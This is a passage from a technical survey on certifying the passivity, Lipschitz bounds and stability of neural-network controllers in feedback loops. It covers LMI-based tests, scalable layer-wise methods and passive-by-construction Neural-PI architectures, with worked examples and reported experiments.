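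Δwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0.

Now choose a diagonal matrix T with entries tᵢ ≥ 0 and require the block matrix

[ 2κI, W₂ − W₁ᵀT ; W₂ᵀ − TW₁, 2T ] ⪰ 0,

where the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks and ⪰ 0 means positive semidefinite: the quadratic form is never negative. Evaluating this form at the vector (Δy, Δw) and dividing by 2 gives

κ|Δy|² + ΔyᵀΔπ − Σᵢ tᵢΔwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0.

The sum is non-negative, so ΔyᵀΔπ ≥ −κ|Δy|², which by definition means the incremental shortage is at most κ. The unknowns κ and T appear linearly, so semidefinite programming can find the smallest κ that the test can certify.

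The argument follows the one for Lipschitz constants in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced a method called LipSDP. Pauli, Funcke and colleagues (2022), in *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints*, state it for any property of the form

ΔyᵀQΔy + 2ΔyᵀSΔπ + ΔπᵀRΔπ ≥ 0.

A Lipschitz bound L corresponds to Q = L²I, S = 0 and R = −I. The survey *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) lists passivity as Q = 0, S = ½I and R = 0, and changing Q to κI allows for a shortage of passivity.

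The blocks have compatible dimensions only if the network has as many outputs as inputs, which passivity also requires. The test therefore does not apply to a controller that reads an angle and an angular velocity and commands one torque. Adding a second output that is always zero makes the test applicable, but the padded network then has a shortage of passivity whenever the angle affects the command. If the command has partial derivatives g₁ with respect to the velocity and g₂ with respect to the angle, the shortage is at least (√(g₁² + g₂²) − g₁)/2.

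The case κ = 0 shows how restrictive the test is. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero block on its diagonal must have zeros in the rest of that block's row, so W₂ = W₁ᵀT. Each neuron's output weights must then be a non-negative multiple of its input weights. Ordinary training does not enforce this pattern, so an LMI applied to a trained network with several inputs will almost always return a positive κ, even if the network is monotone.

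### A network with two neurons

The loss is already visible in the network

π(y) = relu(y) − 0.5 relu(y − 1).

Its slope is 0 for y < 0, 1 for 0 < y < 1 and 0.5 for y > 1. The graph never falls, so the network is monotone and its true shortage is zero. Its weights are W₁ = (1, 1)ᵀ and W₂ = (1, −0.5). With t₁ = 1 and t₂ = 0.5 the matrix in the LMI becomes

[ 2κ, 0, −1 ; 0, 2, 0 ; −1, 0, 1 ],

which is positive semidefinite exactly when κ ≥ 0.5. No other choice of T gives a smaller bound. The LMI must allow for the first neuron being off while the second is on, which would give a slope of −0.5. In the actual network this would require y to be below 0 and above 1 at the same time.

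The LMI cannot exclude that combination because it does not contain the biases, which cancel when one takes differences, as Pauli and colleagues note. The LMI's bound must therefore also hold for the network relu(y − 1) − 0.5 relu(y), which has the same weights but swapped thresholds. That network has slope −0.5 between 0 and 1, so 0.5 is the best bound that any test using only the weights can give.

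Better descriptions of the ReLU don't help here, although they can help elsewhere. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) derives all incremental quadratic constraints that a layer of n ReLUs satisfies. In a network with three hidden neurons, these constraints lowered the Lipschitz bound from 1.2528 to 1.1817, which matches the largest stretch found among ten million random pairs of inputs, but the computation took 3.6 seconds instead of 0.3. The full set also has 4ⁿ conditions, and it doesn't include biases either.

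Cruder tests give looser bounds on the two-neuron network's shortage. Since ΔyᵀΔπ ≥ −L|Δy|², a Lipschitz constant L is also an upper bound on the shortage. Here L = 1, so this test certifies only κ = 1. The product of the weight norms gives a bound of √2 · √1.25, or about 1.58. With the pendulum's damping of 0.6, only the LMI proves the loop stable. The Lipschitz bound is so loose because it ignores the sign of the output and therefore doesn't distinguish strong braking from strong pushing.

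### Several hidden layers

Testing each layer separately is not enough to show that a network is passive, because a composition of monotone maps need not be monotone, as Belkouchi and colleagues point out. For example, a rotation of the plane by 60 degrees is monotone, but applying it twice gives a rotation by 120 degrees, which has a shortage of 0.5. Work on adversarial attacks, which are small input changes meant to fool a classifier, has nevertheless used passivity indices for individual layers. *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) lets an excess in one layer make up for a shortage in another. *Connecting Lyapunov Control Theory to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proves a bound for a chain of layers that each have an excess, though the chain as a whole may still have a shortage.

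Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, instead put all layers into one LMI. They stack the differences of the input and of every layer's output into one vector, add up the slope inequalities of all neurons with non-negative multipliers, and compare the sum with the desired property of the whole network. The property enters through a matrix Q_f that the user can choose, so passivity is one possible choice. For two hidden layers, with W₃ as the output weights, the condition becomes

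[ 2κI, −W₁ᵀT₁, W₃ ; −T₁W₁, 2T₁, −W₂ᵀT₂ ; W₃ᵀ, −T₂W₂, 2T₂ ] ⪰ 0.

Each further layer adds a row and a column of blocks to the matrix, which has one row for each input and each neuron but none for the plant. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the closely related LipSDP has severe scaling problems on deep and wide networks.

Depth also weakens the result. Setting κ = 0 in the condition above forces W₃ = 0, so this LMI can certify a network with two hidden layers as monotone only if its output is constant. For example, relu(relu(y)) is the same function as relu(y) and has no shortage, but the best bound from the LMI is κ = 1/8, with T₁ = ½ and T₂ = 2.

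The reason is geometric. The LMI uses only inner products, so its proof would have to remain valid if the signals were vectors in a plane. There, a neuron that satisfies the slope inequality could turn a vector by 60 degrees and halve its length. Two such neurons would turn it by 120 degrees and leave a quarter of its length, which gives an inner product of −1/8 with the original. For a chain of N neurons the best bound is

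κ = cos(π/(N + 1))^(N + 1),

which is 0.25 for three neurons and about 0.63 for ten. (The same constant appears in the theorem of *Connecting Lyapunov Control Theory to Adversarial Attacks*.) A chain of ten ReLUs would therefore fail the test against the pendulum's damping of 0.6, even though the chain computes a single ReLU.

### Tests on a bounded region

Restricting the inputs recovers some of this loss. Hashemi and colleagues start with a box of allowed inputs and compute an interval for the value entering each neuron in the first layer. They then enclose each activation function between two straight lines over its interval, use these lines to bound the values entering the next layer, and repeat these steps through the last layer.

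The intervals narrow the range of possible slopes. A tanh neuron whose input stays between −1 and 1 has a slope between about 0.42 and 1. A ReLU has slope 1 if its input stays positive and 0 if its input stays negative. Biases matter again because they shift the intervals. If the slopes in the first layer stay above some α > 0, the top-left block of the LMI gains the term 2αW₁ᵀT₁W₁, which may make it possible to certify κ = 0 even for a deep network.

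If y stays between −1 and 1 in the two-neuron network, the second neuron never switches on, so the network reduces to relu(y) and the LMI certifies κ = 0. On the larger interval from −2 to 2, either neuron can be on or off, and the bound returns to 0.5. Splitting this interval at y = 1 restores κ = 0, because the second neuron is off below 1, and above 1 both neurons are on and the slope is 0.5. The line between any two inputs passes through these pieces, so their results combine to cover the whole interval. With many inputs, however, the number of pieces can grow as fast as the number of regions.

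A local certificate is valid only while the plant's output stays inside the region. The storage function can guarantee this, as it did for the pendulum with S < 2. If κ < ρ in the region and every state with S(x) ≤ c has an output inside it, a trajectory that starts with S ≤ c keeps S ≤ c, so its output stays inside the region.

With the smaller limit S < ½, the pendulum's angular velocity stays between −1 and 1, where the two-neuron network has no shortage of passivity. This limit covers every release from rest at less than 60 degrees from straight down. The local bound guarantees the full net damping of 0.6, compared with 0.1 from the global bound κ = 0.5.

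Disturbances can add energy and push the state out of the set, so their size needs a limit too. Actuator limits raise a similar issue, and for unstable plants Calafiore and El Ghaoui require a separate check of the starting set and the input limit. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) defines dissipativity on bounded sets, names passivity as one possible supply rate, and uses α,β-CROWN for the final check. It certifies the loop as a whole but doesn't produce a separate index for the network.

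### What researchers have computed

Experiments by Hashemi and colleagues show how much restricting inputs to a bounded region can tighten a bound, although they concern Lipschitz constants rather than passivity. They trained a ReLU network to recognise handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 neurons, and 10 outputs. Around one test image, the LMI gave a local Lipschitz bound of 6.75, against a global bound of 14.38. The tighter bound roughly doubled the change per pixel that provably leaves the classification unchanged, from 0.028 to 0.059. In randomly generated tanh networks, the local bound approached the global one as the input region grew.

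Their control experiment used a linear plant with two states, position and velocity, which also grow by 20 percent at each step without control. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons to imitate a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step, then searched for an ellipse of states that the loop never leaves. The largest box on which their LMI had a solution had a half-width of 0.669, while the limits on the states allowed 5, so the certified ellipse covers less than 2 percent of the permitted area. The network has two inputs and one output, so the passivity test does not apply to it. The LMI also includes the plant's matrices, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well separate tests would work.

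Later work has used the same kind of constraint mainly for other properties. Pauli and colleagues enforce Lipschitz bounds during training, and *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* certifies convergence and gain for a linear plant in feedback with a network. No published study seems to report certified passivity indices for a set of trained controllers, so it is unknown how large a typical controller's shortage of passivity is, or how far the LMI overestimates it.

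The closest measurements come from image processing. Belkouchi and colleagues trained networks to imitate a camera that blurs and saturates images, and estimated λ_min(Jˢ) at 68 test images. They used power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix until the vector lines up with the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in magnitude. The first run finds a number r at least as large as every eigenvalue of Jˢ in magnitude, and a second run on rI − Jˢ gives the lowest eigenvalue of Jˢ. Neither run requires storing the Jacobian, which would be very large for an image.

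Without any constraint, the lowest eigenvalues in eight experiments ranged from −0.17 to −0.30. Each network therefore has an incremental shortage at least as large as the magnitude of its lowest eigenvalue. Adding a penalty for negative eigenvalues to the training objective raised the lowest values to between 0.007 and 0.019, but made the average error roughly two to five times as large. Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable because the camera model was not monotone.

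The positive values do not prove monotonicity, because a worse image may exist outside the test set. The same limitation applies to *Learning Parametric Monotone Games* (2026), which penalises violations of monotonicity at sampled points or between sampled pairs. Sampling can only give a lower bound on the shortage, whereas the LMI gives an upper bound. For the two-neuron network, the two bounds would place κ between 0 and 0.5.

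## How large a network can be certified, and what does the shortcut lose?

The passivity LMI leaves out the plant, but it still has one row for every neuron. To certify larger networks, researchers summarise the network in a few numbers and check a stability condition that contains only the plant and those numbers. The shortage κ and the Lipschitz constant are two such summaries.

The alternative is to keep every neuron in the stability condition, as Yin and colleagues do. For 5,000 layers of 50 neurons, the matrix would have more than 250,000 rows, and storing all its entries in double precision would take about 500 gigabytes. Summarizing the network avoids this, but many different networks share the same summary, and the proof has to hold for all of them. Most of the evidence on what this loses comes from bounds on slopes and gains, which are related to passivity but discard different information.

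### Bounds on partial derivatives

Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, summarise a controller by a lower and an upper limit on each of its partial derivatives:

aᵢⱼ ≤ ∂πᵢ/∂yⱼ ≤ bᵢⱼ.

When the measurements change by Δy, the change in command i is a sum of contributions, one from each measurement. The contribution qᵢⱼ of measurement j lies between aᵢⱼΔyⱼ and bᵢⱼΔyⱼ, so

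(qᵢⱼ − aᵢⱼΔyⱼ)(bᵢⱼΔyⱼ − qᵢⱼ) ≥ 0.

This inequality has the same form as the sector bound for a single neuron and enters an LMI the same way. For a linear plant, the matrix has one row for each state, each contribution and each command. For a network that maps 15 states to 4 commands, the matrix has 15 + (15 × 4) + 4 = 79 rows, regardless of the number of neurons.

The method also covers nonlinear plants. Jin and Lavaei split the plant into a linear part, which must be stable on its own, and a nonlinear remainder, whose slope they bound. If the LMI has a solution, the loop has finite gain from command disturbances to the state.

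The method was tested on two nonlinear plants with controllers that learned by trial and error. In the first, four aircraft keep a formation, and each measures only the distances to its neighbours. The ordinary Lipschitz bound certified controllers with constants up to 0.8. Each controller ignores most of the state, so most of its partial derivatives are zero, and accounting for these zeros raised the limit to 1.2. Many of the remaining derivatives kept the same sign during training, and using one-sided bounds for them raised the limit to 2.5. For a model of the New England power grid, the corresponding limits were 0.4, 0.6 and 1.1.

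The last improvement in each case has weaker support than the others. Jin and Lavaei infer the signs from the states that the controllers visited in training, but the theorem requires the limits to hold for every possible input. They also assume that the angles stay in the range where their slope bounds apply, which is 90 degrees for the aircraft and 60 degrees for the differences between generators.

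Enforcing the limits sacrificed little performance. In the grid example, an unrestricted controller earned slightly higher rewards at first, but its Lipschitz constant kept growing. After about 500 training iterations its performance began to fall, and it eventually destabilised the grid. The restricted controller reduced the cost from 50.8, under the existing linear controller, to 23.9. The experiments show that the method handles nonlinear plants, but they used only small networks, some with a single hidden layer of five neurons.

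Jin and Lavaei also prove a converse for linear plants. The LMI has a solution if the loop is stable for every controller in a larger class, in which the contributions qᵢⱼ vary independently within their limits. The method's conservatism on linear plants therefore comes from replacing one network with that class.

### Sector bounds for positive systems

In a positive system, states that start non-negative stay non-negative, as concentrations and stocks of goods do. Montazeri Hedesh and Siami (2024), in *Ensuring Both Positivity and Stability Using Sector-Bounded Nonlinearity*, use this property to avoid LMIs altogether. Their networks have no biases and satisfy, entry by entry,

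−Γy ≤ π(y) ≤ Γy for y ≥ 0,

where Γ is the product of all the weight matrices after every entry has been replaced by its absolute value. This holds for ReLU and tanh.

The plant is linear, ẋ = Ax + Bu with y = Cx, and the feedback is u = π(y). If B and C have no negative entries, two conditions guarantee exponential stability from every non-negative initial state. A − BΓC must have no negative off-diagonal entries, which keeps the states non-negative, and all eigenvalues of A + BΓC must have negative real parts. Then ẋ ≤ (A + BΓC)x, and some positively weighted sum of the states decays exponentially.

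In their example, A has rows (−5, 1) and (3, −5), B is (0.5, 1)ᵀ, and the network reads both states. From its weights they obtain Γ = (2.75, 1.47). The eigenvalues of A + BΓC are then about −0.42 and −6.74, so the loop is stable. (They print −1.70 and −6.69, which do not match this Γ, but the test passes either way.)

For a network with layers of 10, 10 and 1 neurons, the calculation took 25 microseconds, against 0.68 seconds for the method of Yin and colleagues. Matrix products remain quick to compute for much larger networks, but the bound may not stay useful, because taking absolute values prevents positive and negative weights from cancelling. When 1,000 equally large terms have random signs, their sum is typically about 3 percent of the sum of their magnitudes.

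Because the bound is symmetric, the zero network satisfies it for any Γ, so the test can succeed only if the plant is stable with no controller. The same restriction applies to a plain Lipschitz bound. An engineer therefore cannot use either bound to show that a network stabilises an unstable plant without first adding a simpler stabilising controller and counting it as part of the plant.

In *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami (2025) remove this restriction by limiting the range of inputs. They compute an interval for each neuron, bound its activation by lines through the origin, and carry the slopes forward to the output. The resulting limits need not be symmetric. Their example is an unstable linear plant whose measured output is the sum of its two states. With negative feedback, u = −π(y), the loop is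 stable if π(y)/y lies between 1.276 and 3. The lower limit is an excess of passivity, which the plant needs because it is unstable on its own.

A network trained to imitate a conventional controller met these limits for outputs between 0 and 12.2, which proved convergence from all non-negative states whose components sum to at most 5.12. The calculation took 0.0005 seconds. The method of Yin and colleagues took 1.03 seconds and certified a smaller region. Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues report a larger region from a quadratic Lyapunov function, but they check its decrease only at sampled points on the boundary, so that region is estimated rather than certified.

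### Lipschitz constants of deep networks

A Lipschitz bound works for plants that are not positive and for networks with biases. The LipSDP method finds one by solving an LMI that contains all the neurons. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, show that it is possible to check this LMI one layer at a time without weakening it. Let W₁, …, W_N be the weight matrices and Λᵢ a diagonal matrix of non-negative multipliers for hidden layer i. Starting from M₀ = I, compute

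Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ Λᵢ Wᵢ Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵢᵀ Λᵢ

for each hidden layer. If every Mᵢ is positive definite, the largest eigenvalue of W_N M_{N−1}⁻¹ W_Nᵀ is an upper bound on the square of the Lipschitz constant.

The best multipliers depend on all layers together. ECLipsE instead chooses each Λᵢ by solving a small semidefinite program that uses only the layers so far and the next one. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses the formula Λᵢ = (2/σᵢ)I, where σᵢ is the largest eigenvalue of WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ. For n hidden layers of m neurons, the amount of computation grows as n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast.

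On a random network with 20 layers of 80 neurons, LipSDP took 303 seconds, ECLipsE 28 seconds and ECLipsE-Fast 0.05 seconds. Their bounds were 76.5, 76.5 and 88 percent of the product of the weight norms, respectively, so ECLipsE lost almost no accuracy by choosing the multipliers one layer at a time. With 30 layers, LipSDP exceeded the 15-minute limit. With 100 layers, ECLipsE took 157 seconds and ECLipsE-Fast 0.14 seconds. ECLipsE handled width less well than depth, exceeding 30 minutes on 50 layers of 300 neurons, while ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds on 50 layers of 1,000 neurons.

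A bound that is quick to compute can still be too large for control. For a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, ECLipsE gave a Lipschitz bound of 57.7, so a small-gain test would require the plant's gain to be below about 0.017. Xu and Sivaranjani did not test feedback loops, and their trained networks, which recognise handwritten digits, have only three layers.

### Splitting the full condition in two

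In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (September 2026), Wang, Seiler, Dullerud and Hu fit the summary to the plant. Their plant is linear with bounded uncertainty, such as a thruster whose strength may be off by a few percent. They split a full LMI, which covers every neuron, into one for the plant and one for the network.

Three matrices connect the two parts. In the simplest case there are no disturbances or uncertainties, and the network reads the whole state, y = x, and returns w = π(y). For the differences Δy and Δw between two runs, define

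s(Δy, Δw) = ΔyᵀY₁Δy + 2ΔyᵀY₃Δw + ΔwᵀY₂Δw.

The plant LMI then says that

V(Δx(k+1)) − V(Δx(k)) < s(Δy, Δw)

unless both differences are zero, where V is a quadratic storage function. The network LMI implies that s(Δy, Δw) ≤ 0 for every pair of inputs. Together they make V fall, so the two runs converge. In the language of dissipativity, s is a supply rate.

Wang and colleagues prove that the full LMI has a solution exactly when some Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ satisfy both parts. The split by itself therefore loses nothing, but it also saves little, because the network LMI still contains every neuron. The saving comes from fixing most of the network's multipliers in advance. The algorithm repeats three steps:

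1. Choose Y₁ and run a fast Lipschitz estimator, such as ECLipsE, on all layers except the last to obtain their multipliers.
2. Keep these fixed and search for V, Y₂, Y₃ and the multipliers of the last layer.
3. If this fails, keep everything found for the network fixed, improve Y₁, and start again.

In the experiments, the method returns "certified" or "unknown" after at most ten rounds. Eliminating the earlier layers one by one leaves an LMI whose size depends on the plant and the widths of the last two layers. For the smallest plant tested and layers of 50 neurons, this LMI has 104 rows at any depth, while the full LMI has 3,004 rows at 60 layers.

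### Passivity and small gain as two choices

Choosing the coupling matrices by hand recovers familiar tests. Wang and colleagues point out that

Y₁ = −I, Y₂ = I/L², Y₃ = 0

gives the small-gain condition, since s ≤ 0 then means |Δw| ≤ L|Δy|. A passivity condition is another choice, which follows from the definitions although they do not discuss it. Let the plant receive u = −w, let the network have as many outputs as inputs, and set

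Y₁ = −κI, Y₂ = ηI, Y₃ = −½I.

With η = 0, the network's condition s ≤ 0 becomes ΔyᵀΔw ≥ −κ|Δy|², which says that its incremental shortage is at most κ. The plant's condition becomes

V(Δx(k+1)) − V(Δx(k)) < ΔyᵀΔu − κ|Δy|²,

which says that the plant has an output excess greater than κ. This is the comparison κ < ρ in discrete time. A discrete-time plant without a direct path from input to output cannot satisfy it with η = 0, so η must be slightly positive. As in continuous time, raising κ by ηL² pays for this, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant.

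The difference between the two choices is visible in the plant

x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + 0.1u(k), with u = −π(x).

Suppose the slope of π lies between 0 and 5, so the network only brakes. The slope of the loop lies between 0.4 and 0.9, and all trajectories converge. The small-gain test fails because a network with Lipschitz constant 5 could also push, which would make the slope 1.4. Including the product ΔxΔw repairs the proof. With V = Δx²,

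V(Δx(k+1)) − V(Δx(k)) = −0.19Δx² − 0.18ΔxΔw + 0.01Δw².

Since Δw² ≤ 5ΔxΔw, the right-hand side is at most −0.19Δx² − 0.13ΔxΔw, which is negative unless Δx = 0.

This advantage can disappear in deep networks. For a chain of ReLUs that computes a single ReLU, the cosine formula gives a passivity LMI shortage of about 0.95 with 100 neurons and 0.999 with 5,000. These values are close to the Lipschitz bound of 1, so the LMI has lost nearly all the information about sign.

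### The measured loss

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on a one-state and a five-state plant, using networks with 50 neurons per layer. They measured the incremental gain, which limits how much a difference between two disturbances can grow on its way to the output. Smaller certified values are tighter. They combined the small-gain test and their own test with several Lipschitz estimators, including EP-LipSDP, which solves the LipSDP problem with an optimiser that needs less memory, and ECLipsE-GC, which replaces the small semidefinite programs of ECLipsE with formulas.

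| Plant | Layers | Full LMI | Small gain, EP-LipSDP | New method, EP-LipSDP | Small gain, ECLipsE-GC | New method, ECLipsE-GC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 20 | 6.48 | 7.40 | 6.51 | 9.28 | 7.75 |
| One state | 40 | 6.47 | 7.44 | 6.52 | 8.80 | 7.48 |
| One state | 60 | 6.41 | 7.14 | 6.46 | 8.11 | 7.03 |
| One state | 80 | no memory | 7.28 | 6.49 | 8.46 | 7.25 |
| One state | 100 | no memory | 7.35 | 6.49 | 9.47 | 7.88 |
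| One state | 5,000 | no memory | no memory | no memory | 7.61 | 6.92 |
| Five states | 20 | 7.76 | 9.82 | 7.91 | 10.74 | 8.85 |
| Five states | 40 | 7.80 | 10.26 | 8.01 | 10.84 | 9.16 |
| Five states | 60 | 7.68 | 9.20 | 7.75 | 10.73 | 8.54 |
| Five states | 80 | no memory | 9.35 | 7.73 | 10.73 | 8.50 |
| Five states | 100 | no memory | 9.72 | 7.98 | 11.40 | 8.75 |
| Five states | 5,000 | no memory | no memory | no memory | 10.29 | 7.72 |

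On a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the full LMI failed at 80 layers and above. A version that exploits the zeros in the matrix gave the same bounds and failed at the same depth. Where the full LMI still worked, the new method with EP-LipSDP came within about 3 percent of it, while the small-gain bounds were 11 to 32 percent higher. At 5,000 layers, EP-LipSDP also ran out of memory and ECLipsE took more than an hour, which left only formula-based estimators. With these, the new method still reduced the bound from 7.61 to 6.92 for the first plant and from 10.29 to 7.72 for the second. The two approaches had similar running times.

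Part of the improvement may come from the way both plants use the network's 50 outputs, which act only through their sum, rather than from the difference between braking and pushing. A general Y₂ can bound that sum directly, whereas the small-gain test has to allow for the largest sum that 50 outputs of a given total size could produce. Ordinary controllers have far fewer outputs, so the gap could be smaller for them. Wang and colleagues do not report training these networks, so the 5,000-layer result is more a test of the computation than of realistic controllers.

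In the second, more realistic experiment, a 12-kilogram spacecraft docks with another. The model has four states: two relative positions and two relative velocities. A linear controller provides most of the control action, and a trained tanh network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons adds a correction. The strength of each thruster may vary by 5 percent. The full LMI bounded the gain from thrust disturbances to the state at 1.15, the new method at 1.23 and the small-gain test at 1.79. With the other estimators, the new method gave bounds between 1.38 and 1.48, so the choice of estimator raised the bound more than the split did.

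This result requires the linear controller. The slope bounds allow every neuron to be off, so even the full LMI can succeed only if the loop is stable without the network.

### Converging trajectories without a resting point

These LMIs prove that any two trajectories under the same disturbance approach each other. If the plant contains an uncertain part that changes with time, the trajectories need not approach a fixed point. Wang and colleagues demonstrate this with the loop

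x(k+1) = (0.5 + βₖ)x(k) + b,

where b is the constant output of a trivial network and βₖ alternates between 0.2 at even steps and 0.1 at odd ones. The LMI has a solution, and the distance between any two trajectories shrinks by at least 30 percent at each step. A resting point x* would have to satisfy both x* = 0.7x* + b and x* = 0.6x* + b, which is impossible unless b = 0. For b = 1, every trajectory ends up alternating between about 2.76 and 2.93.

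If any trajectory converges to a point, all the others converge to the same point. The engineer therefore still has to show that the loop has an equilibrium. A slightly stronger assumption on the uncertainty guarantees that trajectories stay bounded even without an equilibrium.

### The missing experiment

None of these five studies certifies the passivity of a large trained network in a loop with a nonlinear plant. Jin and Lavaei study nonlinear plants, but with small networks and gain-type bounds, and the plants with the deepest networks are linear. The layer-by-layer elimination of Wang and colleagues carries the term Y₃ that links the network's input to its output, so it could also be applied to the passivity LMI. This would allow a shortage of passivity to be computed for very deep networks, although the loss of sign information with depth could leave the bound too large to use.

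## Can a network be built so that it is passive at any size?

The tests described so far start from a finished network. An alternative, called a free parameterisation, is to choose an architecture in which every setting of the weights gives a passive network. Gradient descent can then adjust the weights freely, and the stability proof holds before, during and after training. The network's size doesn't matter because no certificate has to be computed for it, but it does matter which controllers the architecture leaves out.

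### Monotone networks with one input

For a network with one input and one output, Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Structured Neural-PI Control for Networked Systems*, add up ReLUs whose thresholds are in increasing order. For y ≥ 0 the network is

π(y) = a₁ relu(y − b₁) + a₂ relu(y − b₂) + … , with 0 = b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ …,

and a mirror-image set of ReLUs handles negative inputs. Ordinary training could make the graph fall somewhere or put the thresholds out of order. Cui and colleagues therefore train other numbers, mⱼ and nⱼ, which can take any value, and compute the weights from them:

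a₁ = m₁², aⱼ = mⱼ² − mⱼ₋₁² for j > 1, and bⱼ₊₁ = bⱼ + nⱼ².

Between bₖ and bₖ₊₁, the first k ReLUs are on and the others are off, so the slope is a₁ + … + aₖ, which cancels to mₖ². Since the slope is never negative and the graph passes through the origin, the network is monotone and passive for all values of mⱼ and nⱼ.

With m₁² = 1, m₂² = 0.5 and b₂ = 1, the positive half of the network is relu(y) − 0.5 relu(y − 1). This is the two-neuron network for which the LMI could not certify a shortage below 0.5. The LMI does not use the thresholds, whereas this construction fixes their order.

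Cui and colleagues also prove a universal approximation theorem. On any closed interval, such a network can approximate any strictly increasing Lipschitz function through the origin arbitrarily closely. So with one input, almost the only functions the architecture excludes are those that decrease somewhere.

### Several inputs: gradients of convex functions

Thresholds have no natural order when there are several inputs. Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Neural-PI Control with End-to-End Stability and Output Tracking Guarantees*, start from a scalar function g and use its gradient as the network, π(y) = ∇g(y). If g is convex, its graph lies on or above each of its tangent planes, so any two inputs satisfy

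g(y) ≥ g(y′) + ∇g(y′)ᵀ(y − y′),
g(y′) ≥ g(y) + ∇g(y)ᵀ(y′ − y).

Adding the two lines gives (∇g(y) − ∇g(y′))ᵀ(y − y′) ≥ 0, which is the definition of a monotone map.

What remains is to build a g that is always convex. Its layers are

o₁ = φ(V₀y + b₀),  oₗ₊₁ = φ(Uₗoₗ + Vₗy + bₗ),

and the last layer has a single output, g(y). The entries of Uₗ must be positive, which squaring a free parameter can ensure, while Vₗ and bₗ are unrestricted. The activation φ must be convex and increasing. A sum of convex functions with positive weights is convex, and applying a convex increasing function to it preserves convexity. By induction g is convex at any depth and width. The activation can't be tanh, which is not convex. Cui and colleagues use the softplus function (1/β) log(1 + exp(βv)), a smooth version of the ReLU whose sharpness β they also train.

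They state that g is strictly convex, meaning that its graph has no straight segments, for any choice of the Vₗ. This is false when every Vₗ is zero, because g is then constant. Passivity needs only ordinary convexity, but the controller below also uses g to store energy, and strict convexity matters for that.

### Neural-PI control

A proportional controller, which reacts only to the current error, usually leaves some error behind. If a car has to hold 5 m/s against a headwind, such a controller settles at the lower speed at which the error produces just enough force. Engineers therefore add an integral term, which accumulates the error until it disappears. The Neural-PI controller is a nonlinear version of this scheme. For a set-point ȳ it computes

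u = p(ȳ − y) + r(s),  ṡ = ȳ − y,

where p and r are monotone networks. In the 2022 paper each part of the plant has its own one-input networks, and in the 2023 paper p and r are gradients of convex networks. The loop can rest only where ṡ = 0, that is, where y = ȳ.

The plant has to be equilibrium-independent passive with an output excess ρ > 0, and it must have an equilibrium (x*, s*) at the set-point. The stability proof adds two storage functions. One is the plant's S. The other belongs to the integral term and uses the convex function g whose gradient is r:

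B(s) = g(s) − g(s*) − r(s*)ᵀ(s − s*).

This is the height of g above its tangent plane at s*, so it is never negative, and it is zero only at s* if g is strictly convex. Its derivative is −(y − ȳ)ᵀ(r(s) − r(s*)), which cancels the contribution of r to the plant's supplied power. What is left is

Ṡ + Ḃ ≤ (y − ȳ)ᵀ(p(ȳ − y) − p(0)) − ρ|y − ȳ|² ≤ −ρ|y − ȳ|²,

where the second step uses the monotonicity of p.

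The inequality implies that the output converges to the set-point, provided the trajectory stays bounded. Its right-hand side is zero whenever y = ȳ, not only at the equilibrium as Cui and colleagues assume, so their conclusion that the equilibrium is locally asymptotically stable does not follow. Their own power-grid example contradicts it. Ten generators can share the same load at 60 hertz in infinitely many ways, so every equilibrium has others arbitrarily close to it, and a trajectory that starts at one of them stays there. For this reason, the 2022 theorem guarantees only that the output converges. To obtain a unique equilibrium, Cui and colleagues let neighbouring generators exchange their marginal costs, which steers the grid to the cheapest way of sharing the load.

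The theorem requires the loop to have an equilibrium at y = ȳ, which may not exist. The slope of the softplus function stays between 0 and 1, so the gradient of a softplus network is bounded and r can only produce commands in a limited range. If holding the set-point takes more than p(0) and r can provide, the loop has no such equilibrium and the theorem doesn't apply.

### Simulated traffic and power grids

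In the 2023 experiments, 20 vehicles with different preferred speeds had to reach a common speed. In this model, each vehicle tends to return to its preferred speed, which acts like friction and gives the plant an output excess of at least 0.5. The convex networks had three layers, with 20 neurons in each hidden layer. Cui and colleagues also trained a linear PI controller and a network of the same shape with unrestricted weights. Training used 300 six-second trajectories in each of 400 epochs and converged for all three controllers.

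On 100 test trajectories, the structured controller had the lowest transient cost, which measures speed errors and control effort. With a set-point of 5 m/s, the ordinary network seemed stable for about 10 seconds before the speeds diverged. The six-second training runs were too short to show the divergence.

The second plant was a standard model of the New England power grid with 39 nodes and ten generators. The load changed suddenly by up to 100 megawatts at up to three generators. The structured controllers brought the frequency back to 60 hertz, while the ordinary network caused large oscillations. The guarantee is local here, because the grid's storage function is valid only while the angle differences along the lines stay below 90 degrees.

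Generators often can't exchange data in real time. The convex construction can work within such limits if g is a sum of smaller convex networks, one for each group that communicates. With no communication, the ten generators still reached 60 hertz, though more slowly. Training took about 6.5 hours in that case, compared with 73 minutes for full communication and 37 minutes for the ordinary network.

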